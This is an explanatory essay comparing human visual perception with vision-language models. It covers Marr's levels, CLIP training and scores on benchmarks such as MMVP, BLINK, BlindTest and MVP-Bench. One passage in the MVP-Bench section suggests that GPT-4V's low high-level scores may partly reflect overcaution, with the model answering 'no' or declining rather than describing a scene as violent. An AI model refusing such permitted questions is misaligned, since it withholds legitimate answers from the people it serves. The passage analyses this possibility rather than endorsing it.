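# How vision-language models and people differ in seeing, and proposals for perception at several levels

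## How people and vision-language models turn an image into meaning

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user supplies a photograph and a question, and the model writes an answer. Papers also call it a multimodal large language model or a large vision-language model. By 2023 these models could describe photographs fluently, but researchers soon found that many of them failed at visual tasks people find easy, such as counting objects, telling which of two things is nearer, or following a line across a page. Understanding those failures requires some knowledge of how people see, how the models process images, and how experiments compare the two.

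### What a person sees in a photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a coffee cup on a kitchen table, close to the edge. A person looking at it registers light and dark areas and the lines where they meet. They group some of those lines into the outline of the cup. They see that the tabletop is a flat surface extending away from them and that the cup is in front of the wall. They also recognise the cup, the table and the kitchen, and notice that the cup could easily fall.

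Vision scientists sort these achievements into levels. Low-level perception registers simple properties such as orientation, length, position and colour, for example the slant of the table's edge or the brown of the coffee. Mid-level perception organises those properties into contours, groups, surfaces and shapes. This is difficult because objects hide parts of one another. The cup covers a stretch of the table's far edge, yet a viewer sees a single edge continuing behind it. *Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery* describes this linking of local elements into a contour as a key process of mid-level vision. *A conceptual framework of computations in mid-level vision* adds that the visual system must both divide an image into regions and establish which region lies in front. High-level perception recognises objects and interprets what the scene means. Use of these terms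 varies. MVP-Bench, a benchmark of October 2024, applies "low-level" to objects and their attributes.

A viewer needs all three levels to judge whether the cup is in danger of falling. *Perceived Object Stability Depends on Multisensory Estimates of Gravity* explains that an object stays put while its centre of mass lies above the area that supports it, so a push that carries the cup's centre of mass past the table's edge will make it fall. The viewer therefore needs to know where the edge is, what surface the cup rests on, and have some idea of what people do in kitchens. Multi-level perception means perceiving one image correctly at several levels and keeping those levels consistent.

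Two sets of experiments suggest that people take in more than objects when they look at an image, and don't work out all the rest by reasoning. Hafri, Bonner and colleagues (2024), in *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, had participants watch a rapid stream of photographs and press a key for one target, such as a phone in a basket. Participants more often pressed it by mistake for a knife in a cup than for a marker on a garbage can, although the instructions never mentioned "in" or "on". They had apparently registered the relation without looking for it. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, showed 100 people towers of six blocks for one second each and asked them to rebuild the towers from memory. Of 56 towers that would have collapsed, participants rebuilt 36 as more stable and 9 as less stable, though nobody had told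 them that stability mattered. This second result concerns memory more than sight, and it also shows that people's errors follow a pattern.

### From edges to objects, and back again

In *Representing Visual Information* (1977), David Marr gave the classic account of how a visual system could get from an array of light intensities to a description of an object. He proposed three successive representations, each making a different kind of information explicit.

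The first is the primal sketch. It records where intensity changes in the image, using blobs and short oriented elements, each with a position, a contrast and a spatial extent. It also marks significant places with "place-tokens" and joins neighbouring ones by "virtual lines", which record the distance and direction between them. For the photograph, this would give short segments along the cup's rim and the table's edge, and their positions relative to one another. The second stage, the 2½-D sketch, describes the depth and orientation of visible surfaces relative to the viewer, and marks where either changes abruptly. At this stage the tabletop becomes a receding plane. The last stage, the 3-D model, describes the shape in coordinates centred on the object, so that the cup is an upright cylinder with a handle whichever side was photographed. Marr chose this order because early representations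 depend on what a system can compute from an image, while later ones can suit the needs of recognition.

Marr supported his account of the early stages with an experiment by a colleague, Stevens, on patterns made by laying a random field of dots over a shifted, rotated or expanded copy of itself. People see a flow in such patterns. Stevens matched their performance with a procedure that treats each dot as a place-token, draws virtual lines to its neighbours and picks the most common orientation in each neighbourhood. The procedure needed no knowledge of the whole pattern and no input from higher levels.

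Brain recordings broadly fit the idea of a sequence. In *Investigating the temporal dynamics and modeling of mid-level feature representations in humans*, Karapetian, Lenders and colleagues (2026) measured electrical activity at the scalp while 15 people viewed computer-rendered scenes and 20 others viewed short videos of them. Because the scenes were rendered, the researchers knew the exact depth, lighting and surface orientation at every point. Brain activity reflected these mid-level features best between about 100 and 250 milliseconds after the image appeared, later than edges and earlier than the action a character was performing. The boundaries between levels are imprecise because the study defined mid-level features largely by exclusion, as those that neither early visual areas nor areas that process meaning fully account for.

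Human vision also runs from higher levels to lower ones. *View from the top* (2002) proposes that the upward pass is automatic and unconscious, and that conscious seeing begins at the top with the general meaning of the scene, then returns to lower levels for detail as the task demands. On this theory, a person first sees "kitchen, breakfast" and notices the gap between the cup and the edge only on closer inspection. Marr's sequence can still describe the upward pass, but it leaves out the return to lower levels.

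Visual search gives the clearest example of what top-down signals contribute. *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* (Peelen, 2025) reviews evidence that people use a scene to judge where to look and what size of object to expect. For someone looking for a toothbrush, it helps to find the sink first. In one brain-imaging study, people preparing to search for a small object showed activity patterns that matched the table it usually stood on rather than the object. Context also helps people identify objects. Researchers blurred objects until people could hardly recognise them alone. When the blurred objects were put back in their scenes, the brain's response came to resemble its response to the clear objects, starting around 300 milliseconds after the image appeared.

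### The same photograph inside a model

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. The model is old by now, but its design is simple and many later models share it. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and a language backbone writes the answer.

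Software first shrinks the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The vision encoder produces one vector for each patch. Inside the encoder the patches exchange information, so the vector for a piece of the cup also reflects its surroundings. The connector, a small two-layer network, then maps each vector into the space that the language backbone uses for words, producing the visual tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) writes the backbone's full input as X = [E_A; E_T], where E_A holds the N = 576 visual tokens and E_T the M tokens of the user's text. A question of 12 tokens therefore makes an input of 588 vectors. The backbone then generates its answer token by token, as it would for any text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that the visual tokens act like extra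 context and that the language model's architecture needs no change to accept them.

This view can be coarse. Suppose the photograph is square, 3,024 pixels on a side, and shows a 1.2-metre-wide section of the kitchen. Each patch then covers 5 centimetres of the scene, so a cup 8 centimetres wide spans fewer than two patches. If the cup's base is 1 centimetre from the table's edge, that gap is about 25 pixels wide in the original and fewer than 3 after shrinking. The encoder can register details smaller than a patch because it receives all 196 pixels inside each one, but whether the patch's vector preserves the gap depends on what the encoder learned to keep. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 have looked for the stage at which such information disappears.

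Later models accept more pixels. LLaVA-NeXT cuts a large image into several 336-pixel views and encodes each separately. In the set-up used in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), an image produces up to five groups of 576 visual tokens, or 2,880 in total. Long inputs take a lot of computation, and the same paper presents a method for discarding most of these tokens before they reach the backbone. A larger image does not always produce more tokens. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL3.5 divides a view of 448 × 448 pixels into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, then merges each block of four into one token, which leaves 256 tokens per view. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with the same three parts that also merges features four to one, but accepts images at their original resolution, so the number of tokens varies with the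 image.

### What training on captions rewards

The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow because the text people write to accompany images varies so much. Training it to predict only which caption belongs to which image was far more efficient.

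This is contrastive training. Each step takes a batch of N images with their N captions. One encoder turns every image into a vector, another does the same for every caption, and the program computes the similarity s_ij between image i and caption j for all N × N combinations. For image i the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ],

where τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the comparison discriminates. The loss is small when the true caption scores well above all the others. A matching term does the same for each caption across the images, and training lowers the average of the two. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step set 32,768 true pairings against more than a billion false ones.

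If the caption of the cup photograph is "morning coffee", the image vector needs to carry something like *coffee* and *cup* to pick it out from 32,767 others about dogs, weddings and car parts. Encoding the cup's distance from the table's edge doesn't reduce the loss unless the batch also holds a similar photograph whose caption differs on that point, which almost never happens in a batch drawn from the web. Trott, in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, reports this argument from the 2023 paper on What'sUp, a test of spatial relations, which suggests that a model could do well at contrastive training while ignoring where things are. In a related experiment that supports the argument, researchers added false captions with words swapped, so that the zebra ate the grass and the horse drank the water, and CLIP became markedly better at tasks that depend on word order.

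Captions leave out a great deal. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched LAION-2B, the web collection used to train an open counterpart of CLIP, for words of position, number, negation and time, and checked samples of the hits by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions actually describe a spatial relation and 1.7% a count, while the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. They attribute this to people saying what is worth saying. Nobody shown a boy throwing a ball writes that the ball will then fall, because every reader knows it. By the same logic, a caption is especially unlikely to mention the risk to the cup, which a viewer notices at once. What people leave out also depends on what they think they have been asked for. For the same images, people following the instructions for two newer datasets used two to three times as much counting and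 spatial language as those following the instructions for COCO, an older caption collection.

Contrastive training is only the first stage, and models differ in how far later stages can correct its flaws. LLaVA's encoder stays frozen, so later training cannot recover what CLIP discarded, and the connector, like CLIP, is first trained on captions. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL starts with CLIP-style training, after which all three parts are trained together on questions about images. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, also learned from machine-written captions that cover attributes and spatial layout.

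### Scoring a model against people

A score is hard to interpret without a chance level and a human baseline. The chance level is the accuracy that guessing would produce, which is 25% with four equally likely options. The human baseline is people's accuracy on the same items under stated viewing conditions. In What'sUp, each picture shows one object on, under, left of or right of another, and the test-taker picks the right caption from four. Trott reports that people averaged 100% and the best of the 2023 models scored 47.8%. That model had therefore covered about 30% of the distance from guessing to human performance, since (47.8 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) is about 0.30. The same models scored 100% on a similar task about colours, so the test's format is unlikely to explain their low scores on What'sUp.

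Human baselines depend on the test conditions. In a study by Hafri and colleagues, participants confused baskets with cups when they saw each picture for about a second, but they would have been unlikely to do so with more time.

A wrong answer can also come from how the question is asked rather than from poor perception. The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to any yes/no question. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction about the answer's format to its training questions, its score on MME, a perception test made of yes/no questions, rose from 1,197 to 1,324, with the same encoder and image resolution. Its scores on two other tests fell slightly. Kamath and colleagues similarly found that every answer-writing model they tested counted better when it could state a number than when it had to choose from a list.

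Prior knowledge can also interfere with perception. Trott describes a study in which researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a chessboard the wrong number of rows. Five leading models of the time mostly gave the usual number and averaged about 17.5% correct. Telling them to rely only on the image raised accuracy by about two percentage points. A model may also extract the right visual facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The survey *From Perception to Cognition* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is built on this distinction between perception and reasoning.

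For the cup, an experimenter could ask whether it stands on the table, then how many cup-widths separate it from the edge, then what would happen if someone bumped it. A model that gets the distance right and the bump wrong probably has trouble with physics rather than sight. A correct answer about the bump after a wrong distance is harder to interpret, because "it might fall" is a sensible guess about any cup that gets bumped. A second photograph with the cup in the middle of the table helps, because a model relying on general knowledge will tend to give the same answer for both.

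## The simple visual tests that exposed the gap in 2024

At the start of 2024, vision-language models seemed to have moved beyond simple questions about pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4V, released a few months earlier, answered about 57% of the questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems with images. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) wrote that describing a strange photograph, such as one of a man ironing on a moving taxi, had become a routine check for new models. Since one 2024 model scored 90.8% on questions about charts, they thought it reasonable to expect that such models could also tell whether two lines in a chart cross.

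Scores like these depend on knowledge as well as sight. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BLINK*, cite a question from MMBench, another popular benchmark, that shows a hummingbird and asks why people call it ruby-throated. The model needs the picture only to recognise the bird, and its language backbone can supply the rest. Some questions don't need the picture at all. According to TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests*, Google's Gemini could answer 42% of MMMU questions correctly without the images. Three tests from 2024 removed most of this help, and on all three the models fell well short of what people can do.

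### Photographs that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the fault in the vision encoder. Most open models of the time used CLIP, which is trained to match images to captions. The researchers reasoned that if CLIP gives two visibly different photographs almost the same vector, it has probably encoded at least one of them ambiguously. A language model that relies on CLIP would then struggle to tell the two apart.

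Finding such photographs automatically required a second measure of how different two images look. The researchers used DINOv2, a vision encoder that learns from images alone, without captions. For each pair of images they took the two vectors from one encoder and computed their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then did the same with the other encoder, and kept the pairs that scored above 0.95 with CLIP and below 0.6 with DINOv2.

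They inspected these pairs by eye and wrote questions about the differences CLIP had missed, such as whether a dog faces left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model answers about each image separately and earns credit for a pair only if both answers are right, so guessing between two options would get 25% of pairs right on average.

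GPT-4V reached 38.7% and LLaVA-1.5 reached 24.7%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below chance. A model can do worse than chance because, when it can't tell two images apart, it tends to give the same answer for both, so it gets one question right but fails the pair. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Their accuracy on pairs, the measure used for the models, may have been lower, but even if each mistake had fallen in a different pair, it would have been 91.4%, more than 50 points above GPT-4V.

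Tong and colleagues also checked whether the question format explained the result. Swapping the two options moved GPT-4V's score to 40.3%, and relabelling them moved it to 37.3%. They took this stability as evidence that the vision encoder was at fault. Stable scores make a simple preference for one option unlikely, but a language backbone that misread good visual information could produce them too.

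The MMVP researchers' stronger evidence comes from testing CLIP directly. They sorted the MMVP questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and had ten CLIP-type encoders match images to short descriptions. The best encoder got 39.3% of the pairs right. Larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns, those concerning colour and an object's state. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, was weak on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation of 0.87, while the correlation for GPT-4V was only 0.31. Both correlations are rough because each is based on only nine patterns. MMVP also can't be used to estimate how often CLIP fails on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose images that CLIP confuses. They proposed mixing DINOv2's features with CLIP's, an early attempt to give a model more than one kind of vision.

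### Fourteen old problems in a new format

BLINK, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, turns 14 computer vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. The problems, such as judging depth and matching points between two views, long predate language models, and many are hard to put into words. A person can answer most of the questions within seconds.

The researchers took many of the right answers from existing datasets. For visual correspondence, they used two photographs of one scene from a dataset that records the exact geometric mapping between them. They marked a point in the first photograph, used the mapping to find its match in the second, and added three other points as wrong options. For object localisation, they took a correct box around an object and made a wrong one by adding random noise to its position. For the jigsaw task, they cut a photograph into nine pieces and offered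 the true central piece beside another piece from the same photograph. In questions about depth or surface colour, they marked the points with small red circles so that test-takers didn't have to find them from a description.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test half of BLINK. It orders the tasks by how far GPT-4V exceeded chance.

| Task | What the test-taker decides | Chance | People | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro |
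|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | How many objects there are | 25.0 | 93.8 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Visual similarity | Which of two images looks more like a third | 50.0 | 96.7 | 83.1 | 55.9 |
| Art style | Which of two paintings shares the style of a third | 50.0 | 95.3 | 78.6 | 49.6 |
| Spatial relation | Whether one object is, say, to the right of another | 50.0 | 98.3 | 72.0 | 67.1 |
| Jigsaw | Which of two pieces fills a gap | 50.0 | 99.0 | 62.7 | 54.0 |
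| Visual correspondence | Which of four points matches a point in another view | 25.0 | 99.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Relative depth | Which of two points is closer | 50.0 | 99.2 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Multi-view reasoning | Whether the camera moved left or right | 50.0 | 92.5 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Functional correspondence | Which of four points on another object serves the same purpose | 25.0 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
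| Relative reflectance | Which of two surfaces is darker, if either | 33.3 | 95.1 | 38.8 | 46.3 |
| Forensics | Which of four images is a real photograph | 25.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 | 45.5 |
| Semantic correspondence | Which of four points marks the same part of a similar object | 25.0 | 96.1 | 30.0 | 22.1 |
| Object localisation | Which of two boxes fits an object better | 50.0 | 98.0 | 50.4 | 46.4 |
| IQ test | Which of four images continues a pattern | 25.0 | 80.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 |

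GPT-4V averaged 51.26% and Gemini Pro 45.72%, which is 13.17 and 7.63 points above chance (38.09%). People averaged 95.70%, although the researchers themselves supplied the human score for the IQ test. Scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-4V judged overall likeness and artistic style fairly well, but did no better than chance at choosing which of two boxes fitted an object.

Fu and colleagues also tested specialist programs on six of the tasks, using the other half of the questions, and these programs did much better than the general models. DepthAnything, which only estimates depth, picked the closer point 97.6% of the time, against 59.7% for GPT-4V and 99.6% for people. DIFT, which matches points between images, scored 96.5% on visual correspondence, against 42.4% for the better of the two general models. The photographs therefore contained the necessary information, and software could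 extract it. The specialists were further from solving some other tasks, scoring only 68.9% on forensics and 77.6% on reflectance.

According to the subtitle of *BLINK*, these models "can see but not perceive". An experiment with captions clarifies the phrase. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4V describe each image in detail, including the positions of any circles, then gave a text-only GPT-4 just the description and the question. On MMBench, the text-only model beat GPT-4V looking at the images by 5.7 points. On MMMU it scored 47.2%, 9.6 points below GPT-4V, and on BLINK it did no better than guessing. A caption would thus hold most of the information needed for the older benchmarks, but not for BLINK.

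Not every mistake on BLINK is a failure to judge depth or match surfaces. The researchers examined 140 of GPT-4V's errors and found that in 20% of them, the model got a circle's location wrong, so it may have judged the depth of the wrong point. The failures were also less uniform than the slogan suggests. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, raised the average score to 59.03% and scored 85.6% on forensics, up from GPT-4V's 30.3%. But it scored 65.4% on visual similarity, almost 18 points lower than GPT-4V.

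### Crossing lines, touching circles and circled letters

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used no photographs. Eye exams inspired their tests, but they couldn't use an ordinary eye chart because GPT-4o already read those very well. Instead of the separate symbols on an eye chart, they drew simple shapes that touch, overlap or crowd one another, and they assembled seven tasks into a benchmark called BlindTest.

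In the line-crossing task, a model receives an image of two coloured lines, each with one bend, and must count whether they cross zero, one or two times. Four leading models averaged 56.8% accuracy over 1,800 images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They tended to do worse when the lines were closer together.

In the two-circle task, models see two filled circles of equal size and answer whether they overlap, or whether they touch. The circles range from overlapping by a quarter of a diameter to being half a diameter apart. The models averaged 86.7%. Nominal chance is 50%, but ten of the sixteen distances leave a gap, so a model that always answered "no" would score at least 62.5%. GPT-4o scored 75.9%, not far above that, and made some errors even at the widest gap.

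In the circled-letter task, the researchers drew a red oval around one letter of a word such as "Subdermatoglyphic" and asked which letter it was. All four models could spell the word with the oval in place, but they often named a letter next to the circled one and averaged about 79% accuracy. They did slightly better on real words than on a random string of letters, which suggests familiarity with a word helped them guess.

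The full results appear below, again in per cent. The counting task has separate rows for circles and pentagons.

| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 33.3 | 41.6 | 66.9 | 43.4 | 75.4 |
| Two circles | 50.0 | 75.9 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| Circled letter | 5.8 | 74.2 | 83.3 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Counting overlapping circles | 20.0 | 41.3 | 20.3 | 29.8 | 66.5 |
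| Counting overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 1.9 | 77.7 |
| Counting nested squares | 25.0 | 55.8 | 87.1 | 65.0 | 92.1 |
| Rows and columns of a grid | 4.6 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 74.3 |
| Paths on a simple transit map | 33.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 | 58.2 |
| Average | 24.0 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 45.7 | 77.8 |

The four models averaged 58.07%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100% but didn't measure human performance. Their assumption is fair for counting six large circles, but a measured human baseline would have been useful for the smallest gaps between circles and for two circles that meet at exactly one point.

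Every model counted five interlocking circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini miscounted an image with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, likely because the Olympic logo has five rings. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), which uses BlindTest, describes the benchmark's plain graphics as a way to stop models relying on prior knowledge. Gemini's errors suggest that models can still draw on such knowledge when an image shows only a few circles on a white background.

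The researchers then spread the shapes out to test whether crowding caused the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100% once they no longer overlapped, and with three spaces between letters it identified the circled letter 95% of the time. It could evidently interpret the questions and count high enough. Enlarging the whole image made little difference to most results, so low resolution probably wasn't the cause.

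### The argument over the word "blind"

When the paper first appeared in July 2024, its abstract compared the models' sight at best to that of a short-sighted person, and at worst to that of an intelligent blind person making guesses. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) found the failures interesting and useful to know about, but didn't think they justified this conclusion. He likened the failures to language models' inability to count the letters in a word, which doesn't make those models useless.

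The scores support Willison's point that the models are not literally blind. A blind test-taker would average about 24% on BlindTest and would almost never name the circled letter, which the weakest of the four models got right 72% of the time. Short-sightedness is a better comparison because the models had trouble with fine detail, but it implies that the detail never enters the model.

Later work by the same researchers, however, suggests that the models' vision encoders do capture the necessary detail. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of the encoders in two small open models, and these classifiers solved the line and circle tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. Using the same encoder output, the models scored between 33% and 84%. The revised abstract reports this finding and no longer mentions short-sightedness or blindness, although the main title kept the word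 "blind". A workshop version dropped the word from its title, *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words*. Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi restated the position in a September 2026 interview for Auburn University's news site (Wingard, 2026, *Doctoral student in CSSE is lead author on research paper*), describing models that capture a small detail but lose it before it reaches "the language space". He in effect concedes that the models aren't blind, but maintains that they often can't report what their encoders register.

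This result also complicates an explanation that Anh Nguyen, another of the paper's authors, gave to TechTalks in 2024. Nguyen pointed out that most models extract visual features before processing the question, so the encoder can't adjust to a question about a tiny gap between two circles. People, by contrast, adjust their attention to the task. Yet in the two models the researchers probed, the encoder had preserved the gap anyway. The result also doesn't fit easily with Tong and colleagues' diagnosis that the encoder was at fault. Both findings can be true, because MMVP uses photographs that CLIP confuses, while BlindTest uses drawings whose details CLIP appears to preserve.

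### What later models score

All these scores are now out of date. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, from November 2025, reports a BlindTest score of 87.0% for a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model. That is 9 points above the best model of 2024. The report also gives scores for OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini, which got 75.8% at its high reasoning setting and 62.0% at its minimal one. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, by contrast, had found no benefit from longer reasoning. In their tests, a "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71.6% and the ordinary version 72.8%. Reasoning still doesn't help every model, as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored slightly lower, at 85.1%, when it reasoned first.

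However, Wingard reports that eight state-of-the-art models averaged only 46% in the version of the BlindTest paper that a journal accepted in 2026, which is lower than the average of the four models in 2024. This doesn't show that the best models have got worse, because an average over eight models can include several weak ones, and the article neither names the models nor gives their individual scores.

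Progress on BLINK has been slower. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a best Qwen3-VL score of 69.1%, from a version with 8 billion parameters. Two larger versions scored lower. GPT-4V had covered about 23% of the distance from guessing to human performance, and this small open model covers about 54%. Because the model dates from 2025, its score is a lower bound on what the best models could do by late 2026.

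MMVP seems to have become less common in such comparisons. Saxena and colleagues chose eight established benchmarks for their study, including BLINK but not MMVP. BLINK also has a harder successor, *BLINK-Twice* (2025), which combines perception with reasoning. On that benchmark, writing out intermediate steps improved some answers, but models that reasoned mainly in words still depended on what they had first taken from the image.

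## The case for perception at several levels, October 2024

The questions in BLINK and BlindTest concern points, boxes and lines, and a test-taker can answer most of them without knowing what a scene means. But people often look at a photograph to find out what is going on, and the answer can depend on one detail. In *MVP-Bench*, Li, Xie and Kan (2024) give the example of a person carrying a shopping bag. If a gun replaces the bag, the scene suggests violence, even though the rest of the picture is the same. They asked vision-language models questions to test both whether the models notice such a change and whether they understand what it implies.

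### One photograph in two versions

MVP-Bench contains 530 pairs of images, each with a natural photograph and an edited version that changes something important to the scene's meaning. Its 1,872 questions, which the researchers checked, fall into five high-level categories, such as a person's behaviour or role, and 13 low-level categories, which cover objects and their attributes. Recognising an object such as a gun is usually considered high-level perception, so the benchmark's low-level scores are weak evidence of how well models perceive edges, lengths or contours. This may partly explain why clinical tests in 2025 found the opposite order, with models weaker at the lower levels.

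One pair shows a person with a tennis racket, which becomes a gun in the edited version. A low-level question might be whether the person is holding a racket, and a high-level question might be whether the person is playing a sport. The expected answer to both is yes for the photograph and no for the edited version. To answer the high-level question correctly from the image, a model has to recognise the gun and then change its interpretation of the person, even if everything else in the picture still suggests tennis.

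The main measure is pair accuracy, which Li and colleagues call qAcc. As in MMVP, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images. If the correct answers for the two images are "yes" and "no", a model that always answers "yes" gets half of its answers right but has a pair accuracy of zero.

Li and colleagues tested ten open models and two from OpenAI, GPT-4V and GPT-4o. GPT-4o reached a pair accuracy of 74.44% at the low level and 56.09% at the high level. The difference of 18 points is the benchmark's best-known result, but the metric accounts for part of it. On single answers GPT-4o scored 86.85% and 76.09%, a difference of less than 11 points. If its errors on the two images were independent, its pair accuracy would be the square of its single-answer accuracy, which gives about 75% and 58%. Those figures are close to the ones observed. Squaring widens the difference because

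a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b),

and here a + b is about 1.63. Counting errors gives a steadier comparison. GPT-4o made about 1.8 times as many errors at the high level on single answers, and failed about 1.7 times as many pairs. High-level questions were therefore harder for it on either measure, but the drop from 74% to 56% makes the difference look larger than it was on individual images.

The two measures together also give the proportion of questions for which a model gets exactly one of the two images right. If p is pair accuracy and a is single-answer accuracy, this proportion is 2(a − p). The table shows it in per cent, calculated from the published scores. GPT-4V's single-answer score is rounded.

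| Model and level | Single answers right | Both images right, if errors were independent | Both images right, observed | Only one right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, low | 86.85 | 75.4 | 74.44 | 24.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o, high | 76.09 | 57.9 | 56.09 | 40.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4V, high | 69.1 | 47.8 | 39.57 | 59 | 1 |

Getting only one image right usually means that the model gave the same answer to both. GPT-4o got only one right on up to 40% of the high-level questions, and it almost never got both wrong. Results differ on other tests. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) keeps the same picture, a classic visual illusion, and reverses the question. Claude models gave opposite answers, as they should, to 86–89% of these question pairs. In 27–30% of all pairs, though, the answers were opposite and both wrong, so a model can be consistent without seeing correctly.

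People scored between 95% and 98% on a sample of MVP-Bench's yes/no questions, and about 93% on multiple-choice ones. The yes/no figures appear to count each answer separately, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4o's 87% at the low level and 76% at the high level, which are roughly 10 and 20 points lower.

### Edited images, cautious models and contestable answers

The models did worse on edited images than on natural ones. Li and colleagues conclude that models don't generalise to the meaning of synthetic images as people do. Flaws left by editing, such as odd edges or an object that looks slightly wrong, could also explain the gap if they affect models more than people. Another possible explanation is that the models had already seen the natural photographs. Kanade and Ganu (2025) point out in *Do You See Me* that MVP-Bench draws on EMU, an existing dataset about edited images and misinformation,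 so models may have been trained on some of its pictures. Familiarity with the originals would widen the gap.

An edit also makes what is visible conflict with what is likely. A person dressed for tennis usually holds a racket, so a model may answer that they do even when the edited photograph shows otherwise. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined such conflicts layer by layer and found that models registered the visual evidence even when their final answer followed the expectation. In the larger of two InternVL2 models, the answer that matched the image outscored the expected answer at the final layer in 87% of colour questions, compared with 58% in the smaller one. A wrong answer about an edited photograph therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to see the edit.

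Caution may also lower the high-level scores. A model that avoids calling strangers violent may answer "no" or decline to answer, and the scoring counts a refusal as an error. GPT-4V's results fit this explanation well. Given its single-answer score, its pair accuracy had to be at least about 38%, and it was 39.57%. Nearly all its errors therefore fell in pairs where it got the other image right, as they would if it said "no" whenever it was unsure. A model that couldn't tell the two images apart would show the same pattern, but that seems less likely here because replacing a racket with a gun is a much more obvious change than the differences in MMVP. GPT-4o's errors look more independent, so caution probably explains less of its shortfall.

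The most serious problem is that the expected answers may not be the only right ones. Li and colleagues write that the gun in their example implies "criminal or violent activity", but a person with a gun may be a police officer, a hunter, an actor or a competitive shooter. In the last case, "playing a sport" would still be true of the edited tennis player. The high human scores show that people agreed on the expected answers, but people can agree because they share a stereotype. By contrast, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes only questions that pass checks for clarity and for having a single answer.

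Questions about what most viewers would infer are still useful. They are needed to study how an edited photograph might mislead the public, whether or not the inference is fair. But a low score on such questions can reflect a disagreement about what to infer, and Li and colleagues' claim about perception is strongest where the high-level answer follows closely from something visible.

### From details to meaning

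Li and colleagues argue for multi-level perception on the grounds that small details can change what a scene means, so a model that misses them, or sees them but doesn't infer what they imply, will misunderstand the scene. *VCU-Bridge* (2025) shares this premise but criticises MVP-Bench for testing the levels without linking them. A model might correctly answer both "gun" and "not playing tennis" without using the first to infer the second.

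The benchmark that accompanies *VCU-Bridge* links the levels with chains of three multiple-choice questions. The first is about something visible, the second about its significance, and the third about an interpretation. For example, dark clouds and a hunched posture show a person alone in bad weather, which suggests gloom. On pictures with an implied message, GPT-4o scored 95.50%, 85.25% and 62.75% at the three levels, while people scored 99.25%, 96.00% and 86.50%. Different students answered each level, so the human figures don't show how well any one person followed a whole chain. People agreed less with the answer key at the third level, which supports the worry that high-level answers are contestable.

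When GPT-4o could see its earlier answers, its score on the third question rose from 62.75% to 76.50%. Across all the tasks, the share of chains with three correct answers rose by 15.94 points, to 68.18%. These gains are weaker evidence than they appear that correct details help a model reach the right interpretation, because of how the questions were made. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated each chain from the top down, writing the interpretation first and then lower-level questions whose answers had to support it. The wording of the earlier questions may therefore contain hints about the final answer, which a model could use without understanding the image any better.

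The effect was smaller in a training experiment. The researchers trained one copy of a Qwen3-VL model on 10,000 questions about interpretation and another on 10,000 questions spread over all three levels. The second copy completed 48.25% of the chains, compared with 47.00% for the first. The scores come in steps of 0.25 points, which implies a test of about 400 chains, so the second copy completed about five more than the first.

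### Descriptions that serve many tasks

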